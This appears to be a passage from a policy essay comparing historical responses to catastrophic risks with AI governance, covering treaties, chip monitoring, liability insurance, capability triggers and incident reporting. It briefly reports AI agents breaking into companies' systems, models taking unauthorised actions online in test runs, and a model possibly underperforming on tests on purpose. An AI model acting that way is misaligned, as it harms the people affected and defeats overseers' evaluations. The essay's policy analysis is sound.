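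The treaty of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998. Poorer countries got extra time and, later, money. Trade sanctions dealt with free-riding because, according to a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, staying out meant losing valuable trade once most countries had joined. The treaty probably did more than formalize cuts that countries would have made anyway. One projection based on earlier trends has CFC production tripling over fifty years without it.

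### Four other early responses

Asteroid detection, one of Posner's examples of neglect, later became a modest success. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. Congress pressed NASA for a search, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It met that goal slightly late, on a budget that began at a few million dollars a year. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, in a test that cost about $325 million. NASA has done less well with smaller asteroids. Congress told it to find 90 per cent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half.

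The year 2000 bug was far more expensive. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known about this for decades, but most organisations started repairs only in the later 1990s, when some card machines were already rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000. Common estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion. Companies and public bodies spent most of this fixing their own systems, since a bank that did nothing might be unable to pay its customers. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, so critics think much of the work was unnecessary. But those countries relied less on old computers and could use repairs others had already made.

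The warning about nuclear testing came in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific scattered fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died. Scientists still disagreed about how many people fallout would kill. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued for years about a complete ban, largely because the United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil to tell underground tests from earthquakes. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made both superpowers more willing to agree. In July 1963 the three countries left out underground tests and negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks. Each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors, and both gave up little by signing.

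The biologists acted before anyone had been hurt. By 1973 they could join DNA from different species, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Some participants, including James Watson, argued against formal rules. Lawyers at the meeting warned that victims of an accident could sue, which probably helped the supporters of rules prevail. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from anyone who broke them. The precautions delayed research briefly and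 required some expensive laboratories.

### Two failures

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons also began under favourable conditions. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, scientists broadly agreed on the danger, and only two countries really had to reach a deal. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto the punishment of violators.

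The Soviet Union would have to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until later. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could abandon the process before giving up much. The Soviet counterproposal shifted the risk to the United States, the only country that had bombs. Countries would have to destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish its own violators.

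In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed, as *you need to know about the baruch plan* points out.

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Even so, the United States, the only country with the bomb, had seriously considered giving it up, which would have sounded absurd a few years earlier.

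The failure to prepare for the next pandemic is of a different kind, because it followed a disaster. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion on preparation over seven to ten years. That was little compared with the trillions Covid-19 had cost, but Congress declined to fund most of the plan. In 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines.

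Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement that year, after more than three years of talks. The United States took no part, no body can enforce the agreement, and negotiators left open how countries would share samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them. Catastrophe-neglect theory predicts that strong action will come only after a disaster, but the response to Covid-19 suggests that even a disaster may not bring it about.

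### What the cases have in common

Eight conditions recur in accounts of why people acted. The scores below are judgements, and a historian of any one case might disagree with some of them.

| Condition | Ozone | Asteroids | Year 2000 bug | Test ban | Asilomar | Baruch Plan | Pandemics after Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Action | Action | Action | Action | Action | Failure | Failure |
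| Experts agreed | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visible sign of harm | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap substitute or fix | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Few decisive actors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compliance easy to check | Yes | Not needed | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Date or threshold | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
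| A producer stood to gain | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Existing body able to act | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |

On this scoring, none of the eight conditions is necessary, because each was missing or incomplete in at least one success. The exception is checking compliance in the asteroid case, where there was no rule to break. Expert agreement and visible harm are not sufficient, because both failures had them.

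In all of the successes, action looked worthwhile to those who had to take it. The year 2000 repairs were expensive, but each company was protecting itself. The nuclear powers gave up little by accepting the test ban. Sunstein says the Montreal Protocol was not a prisoner's dilemma for countries such as the United States, because they gained by acting whatever others did. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* likewise concludes that protecting the ozone layer was much easier than it looks at first glance. These successes therefore do little to refute the free-riding explanation, because in most of them the incentive to free-ride was weak or somebody found a way around it.

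Sunstein compares Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Both treaties addressed invisible, long-lasting gases and needed many countries to cooperate, but the United States led the Montreal effort and blocked Kyoto. Prominent studies estimated that Kyoto would cost the United States far more than it would benefit Americans, and the Senate voted 95–0 against a treaty of that kind.

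### How far to trust the pattern

The five successes are on the list because people acted, so a feature they share may not be the reason people acted. Suppose people had acted in time against 20 of 100 great dangers, and that 16 of those 20 and 64 of the 80 neglected dangers had come with a visible warning. The warnings would have made no difference, since people would have acted against a fifth of the dangers with a warning and a fifth of those without, but they would look important to anyone who studied only the successes. Adding two failures helps, but nobody has a full list of dangers that societies ignored.

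It is also hard to know whether a past effort succeeded. People acted on the year 2000 bug and on asteroids, but we can't be sure that disaster would have followed if they hadn't. A single failure can mislead too. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as one observation, whose outcome a single large shock might have changed, so they look for lessons in the decisions made along the way.

Accidents within one industry are fairer to compare because more stays the same between them. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to no treaty. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments negotiated two binding treaties within five months, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary action plan. Chernobyl's fallout had crossed borders and clearly came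 from one reactor. The IAEA also had experts and lawyers whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, so nobody had to build a new institution.

The ozone hole and Covid-19 suggest two further conditions for turning a warning into an international agreement: a ready-to-use solution and governments with aligned interests. But this evidence comes from a handful of well-documented cases that people already cite in arguments about AI, so it can suggest what to look for but can't show how often a warning leads to a treaty.

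Action against a risk can even follow a warning about something else. AI Impacts notes that opposition to genetically modified organisms rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, after the mad cow disease scandal and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither event had much to do with modified crops, but supermarkets removed these crops and several governments banned them.

### How AI scores

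| Condition | AI in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | Not met | Many researchers think a catastrophe possible, but estimates run from negligible to more likely than not. |
| Visible sign of harm | Partly met | AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, but nobody died. |
| Cheap substitute or fix | Not met | No proven method makes very powerful AI safe, and waiting for one means giving up profit. |
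| Few decisive actors | Met | A handful of companies, most of them in two countries, build frontier models with chips from a few suppliers. |
| Compliance easy to check | Partly met | Satellites can find the largest data centres. Smaller ones are easier to hide. |
| Date or threshold | Not met | Forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, and nobody knows which ability would be the dangerous one. |
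| A producer stands to gain | Partly met | Some developers ask for rules that bind their rivals, but none sells a safe replacement for frontier AI. |
| Existing body able to act | Partly met | The European Commission can remove a model from its market. No American agency has clear power to stop one. |

AI has neither a cheap fix nor a date. Each of the five successes had at least one of these, and the Baruch Plan had neither. This pattern could be a coincidence, because eight conditions make 28 possible pairs, and with only five successes some pairs will look decisive by chance. A better reason to worry is that a cheap fix makes it easy to act early and a date makes it hard to put off an expensive fix, so without either, it is tempting every year to delay.

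AI's greatest disadvantage is probably how much developers and governments would give up by limiting it. CFCs were not especially profitable, and DuPont could hope to sell their replacements. Developers expect frontier AI to earn them enormous sums, and a government that limits it may also fear losing military power. Nobody can say how long a limit would last, either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and finds none with specific criteria for ending its limits altogether.

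Costs can fall, however. When UNEP, the UN's environment agency, assessed the options for replacing CFCs, it noted that new options were appearing so quickly that cost estimates based on what was then known might be too high. Research could also make AI safety cheaper, though customers often want the same abilities that make a model dangerous.

### When experts disagree

Expert disagreement did not prevent the test ban or the Asilomar rules, but in both cases the burden was small enough that people could accept the precaution without settling who was right. People who put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent and people who put it at 20 per cent can both support a rule requiring companies to report incidents, but they are much less likely to agree on a halt that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Disagreement about AI therefore matters more when the proposed rule is stricter.

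Uncertainty about where the danger starts causes a similar problem. In some experiments on climate cooperation, members of a group decide how much money to give up, and they avoid a shared loss only if the total reaches a threshold. People tend to cooperate to reach the threshold when they know it, but are tempted to gamble when it is uncertain. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold before groups act. Even then, the groups did not give enough to be sure of avoiding the loss in the worst case.

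Nobody can locate the danger point for AI nearly that precisely. A government could still set a legal limit, for example on the computing power used to train a model. Everyone could coordinate around such a limit, as drivers do around a speed limit, but it would not frighten people the way a known danger point would.

### Could anyone check?

Having few decisive actors helps only if they can trust or monitor one another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the Baruch Plan with the more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in collective restraint.

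Governments can monitor one another most easily by tracking the supply of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of these chips, and only three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from the factory, or governments could halt production.

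Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch located only 15 per cent of the total through its catalogue of large data centres. It used public sources and looked only for big sites, so governments with spies and inspectors should do better. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, the search for hidden data centres will become unworkable before the other controls do. They assess only what is technically possible, not whether governments would agree to it.

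Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted inspections and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos and space rockets did not, so the two countries could tell them apart by satellite, and they agreed on limits. AI looks more like the rockets of 1964, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. AI is also used across the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector might learn many secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

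Countries have solved hard inspection problems before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than fifty years. But good verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement lasts. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) gives the example of the United States' 2018 withdrawal from the deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

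The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty made it easier to verify by banning only the tests they could detect. An AI treaty could do the same by covering only the largest data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that inspectors could locate large data centres within days or weeks, and that those with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent would be hard to hide. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but developers could move their work to smaller sites, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground.

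## Which safety policies follow if the theory is right?

Each cause of neglect calls for a different remedy. A treaty on large data centres could ease the race between countries, but it would do little to keep the public interested or to persuade an agency that AI is its job. Convincing more people of the danger does nothing to restrain a company that already believes in it but fears its rivals.

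### Promises that bind only if rivals are bound

In the earlier example of 20 states profiting from a dangerous technology, states gained by holding back only if at least seven did so together. But any one of the seven could do better by resuming alone, since it would regain its profit of 30 and suffer only 5 more harm.

A treaty can remove this temptation if it lapses when membership falls below seven. A state that leaves still regains 30, but the other six then resume too. It suffers 5 from each of the seven, or 35 in all, so it does better by staying. This works only if members can detect cheating and would carry out the threat to resume.

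If the treaty needs only seven members to take effect, the 13 states outside keep free-riding, and an eighth member would gain by leaving because the treaty would survive without it. If it needs all 20, every state ends up 70 better off than in the full race, but a single refusal prevents the treaty from starting. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators chose a middle course, in which the treaty took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

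Companies could make similar pledges, promising to pause if named rivals also pause and an outside inspector confirms it. One-sided promises have a poor record. In May 2024, 20 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of them failed to do so. Anthropic cited collective action problems when it dropped its own pledge to pause.

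A conditional pledge requires nothing of a company until others join, so a company can sign one insincerely by making it depend on a rival that will never agree. Companies that slow down together may also face lawsuits under competition law. A law that binds every developer avoids both problems, but only within one country.

### Making companies pay

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when no regulator is watching. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few American cases settle how careful an AI developer must be, or whether the developer or its customer pays when an agent causes harm.

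Even clear liability law gives a company too little incentive to prevent an accident when the harm would exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company has $5 billion to lose, and a precaution that costs $150 million a year would cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 2 to 1 per cent. The precaution would reduce the company's expected loss by only $50 million a year, which is less than it costs.

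| Expected yearly saving from the precaution | $20 billion accident | $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| To the public and the company together | $200 million | $10 billion |
| To the company, without insurance | $50 million | $50 million |
| To the company, with $20 billion of compulsory cover | $200 million | $250 million |

Without insurance, the company won't spend $150 million on a precaution that saves it $50 million. If the law makes it buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer prices the risk accurately, the precaution cuts its premium by $200 million and is worth taking. Insurance therefore solves the problem for the $20 billion accident, but not for the catastrophe. The company would still refuse to spend $1 billion on a similar precaution that would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

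One answer is to charge companies for near misses, while they can still pay. Suppose that, on average, 100 minor incidents precede each $1 trillion catastrophe. Charging $10 billion for each incident would then cost careless companies as much, on average, as paying for the catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using punitive damages in this way. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes making developers liable for events that "easily could have caused catastrophic losses". However, courts would have to guess the right charge, because there has been no AI catastrophe to base it on.

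The $20 billion in the table, a generous upper limit on what commercial insurers could cover, comes from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurer, judged from 2025 finances that a bill of that size would probably bankrupt several start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public and could probably pay it too. Compulsory insurance would therefore change the incentives of smaller developers the most, though the largest developers build most of the frontier models.

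For large developers, the main benefit would come from having one insurer cover several of them. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any one owner does. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

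American nuclear power works somewhat like this. If any reactor has a serious accident, all operators may have to contribute up to about $160 million for each reactor they own, so they have reason to care about one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, whereas a fault in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

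Insurers today offer nowhere near $20 billion of AI cover. CSIS reports that OpenAI can apparently get only about $300 million, and that state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the head of one AI insurer said cover worth billions doesn't exist.

Insurers may also fail to reward safety. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, examined insurance against hacking. Insurers in that market rely heavily on questionnaires and mostly set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so a customer that improves its security often pays no less. The lawyers that insurers provided sometimes kept details of an attack out of written records in case someone sued.

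### Duties that start without a new vote

If public attention fades quickly, a policy that depends on sustaining it for years will probably fail. Advocates can draft bills before a crisis so that Congress has something ready to pass. A regulator with its own income can keep its staff after the public loses interest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, although that gives it a stake in the industry's survival.

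Legislators can also agree in advance on a trigger that brings a safety duty into force without another vote. The duty then applies even if they later do nothing, which is what the theory predicts. Some American unemployment benefits have such a trigger. They automatically last longer once a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A later vote can still undo or weaken a trigger, as when Congress repeatedly softened the automatic spending cuts it had passed in 2011.

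A trigger for extra AI safeguards could depend on computing power, a model's abilities or the estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours computing power as a first filter and measured abilities as the main trigger. Risk would be the ideal measure, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese regulators register a public model only if its developer has tested it for dangerous abilities and committed in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. With invented figures, a trigger for biological weapons might work like this:

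1. Before training, the developer sets a threshold. Extra safeguards must start if the model raises the share of untrained people who can complete a set of test tasks by at least 20 percentage points.
2. The developer recruits 80 volunteers. Four of the 40 who use only the internet succeed (10 per cent), compared with 14 of the 40 who also use the model (35 per cent). The increase is 25 points, so the model has crossed the threshold.
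3. The developer must now tell the regulator, restrict access inside and outside the company, protect the model from theft and block dangerous questions.
4. Another 40 volunteers try the model with these safeguards, and five succeed (12.5 per cent). The increase has fallen to 2.5 points, so the regulator can register the model. If it had stayed above 20, the public release could not go ahead.

With a preset trigger, nobody has to decide under pressure whether a 25-point increase is alarming. But with groups this small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 42 points, so the rule must also cover unclear results. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold. A preset trigger can therefore work despite commercial pressure, at least when it does not require the company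 to stop.

Zhang and colleagues concede that thresholds work less well against dangers nobody has foreseen. A developer might also set its threshold too high, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test. Triggers based on harm come later still. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage and a federal judge agreed, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

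Without a trigger agreed in advance, governments may improvise. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted them. That was fast, but companies can't prepare for a rule if they learn about it on the day it applies.

### Learning without a disaster

An exercise can give officials some experience of an event that has never happened. In 2019 American officials rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They found too little protective equipment and confusion about which agency was in charge, but Covid-19 arrived before the government had fixed either problem. An exercise is therefore more useful if the law requires someone to publish the failures and correct them by a set date.

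Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which companies, data centre owners and officials talk through past incidents and near misses. Exercises based only on the past could repeat the mistake of people on flood plains, who prepare for the last flood, so some exercises should go beyond past events. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for emergency plans and warns that people may respond to an incident with "shallow, local patches" that leave the wider danger in place.

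Incident reports let a society learn from small failures. Schwarcz and Wolff want to make them compulsory because companies hid many cyberattacks to protect their reputations, so insurers and regulators did not know how common attacks were. Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting lesser mistakes, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. CSIS wants the US government to build a database of AI incidents modeled on this system.

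The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It also makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Reports are more useful when they include how often nothing went wrong. CSIS says that Britain's AI Security Institute found models taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent. Researchers can compare that rate with the rate for next year's models, whereas a list of incidents might grow only because people ran more tests.

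Someone also has to act on the reports. A law could name one official who must tell legislators each year which models crossed a threshold, which incidents remain unexplained and which powers the office lacks. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee similarly reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and the government has to reply. The committee cannot force ministers to act, but the fixed date brings the subject back to Parliament even when it is out of the news.

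### When precautions do harm

Wiener supports early precaution, but he warns that a badly chosen precaution could itself create a catastrophic risk. Precautions taken in alarm can kill people. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear plants and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

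A long pause in AI could create a similar trade-off. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for three years while the supply of computing power doubles every year. If they then lift the limit all at once, developers could train models with eight times as much computing power, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study models of intermediate size. Raising the limit gradually would avoid the jump. A government that can shut down any model could also use that power against companies or speech it dislikes.

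Safety rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Compliance that costs $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million, but only 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion. Exempting small developers helps, but the rules would then not cover a dangerous model if one of them built it.

The greatest harm from safety policies may be that they delay AI's benefits or prevent them entirely. Baum (2014) calls the choice between risking catastrophe and living without a valuable technology the "great downside dilemma". Suppose AI would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, and a rule delays it by six months. The delay leads to 50,000 deaths, but the rule still saves lives on average if it cuts the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by more than 1 in 160,000. If AI would prevent nearly all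 deaths, which is closer to what Bostrom imagines, the same delay would lead to about 31 million deaths. The rule would then have to cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points to save lives on average.

The Cato Institute makes a strong case against detailed instructions on how to build AI, but a much weaker one against incident reports and tests, which would supply the knowledge that early rules lack. Opponents of early regulation say nobody can yet write good rules. The Cato Institute fears that pressure to "do something" will produce laws that hurt the people they are meant to help, that one state's law will in effect bind the whole country, and that rules will block uses nobody has imagined yet. Trump argued in September that the government already had adequate powers, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

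Waiting also makes an industry harder to restrain. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. A pause would cost the company more after such commitments than before them.

### What still makes sense if the risk is small

| Remedy | If the risk of catastrophe proves small |
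|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Still help against hacking, fraud and faulty products |
| Exercises and a named lead | Cost little, and help with ordinary cyberattacks |
| Triggers based on ability | Testing costs money, but the safeguards never start if no model becomes dangerous |
| Liability | Still compensates people whom AI harms in ordinary ways |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Should be cheap, but insurers may overcharge for a risk they cannot measure |
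| Government approval before release | Delays useful models for little gain |
| A long pause | Gives up years of benefits for almost nothing |

Triggers are attractive partly because people can support them without agreeing about the risk. Holden Karnofsky, who studied AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this argument for "if-then commitments". A sceptic who thinks AI will never help a novice build a biological weapon should expect a rule for models that can do so never to apply. But someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent could reasonably think the cheap remedies far too weak.

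### The 18-month problem

If a law with the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay had passed in January 2025, it would have taken effect in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. Its drafters would have written it before Anthropic released its first coding agent.

If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, a law that takes effect 18 months after it passes would apply to models that can handle tasks eight times as long as when it passed. If the length doubles every four months, the tasks would be almost 23 times as long.

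Some of the delay is useful, because a regulator needs time to hire experts and design tests, and hasty rules are more likely to be bad. But the parts of a law don't all have to take effect together. Emergency powers could apply immediately, and incident reporting could start soon after. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require rules within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast. The law could also let the regulator update the technical thresholds itself, under a power that expires on a set date unless Congress renews it.

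Thresholds based on what a model can do should stay useful longer than limits on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips. The European code also calls for developers to describe at least one level of ability that their models have not yet reached and estimate when they will reach it. If a developer expects to reach that level in nine months, a rule that takes effect in 18 months will be nine months late.
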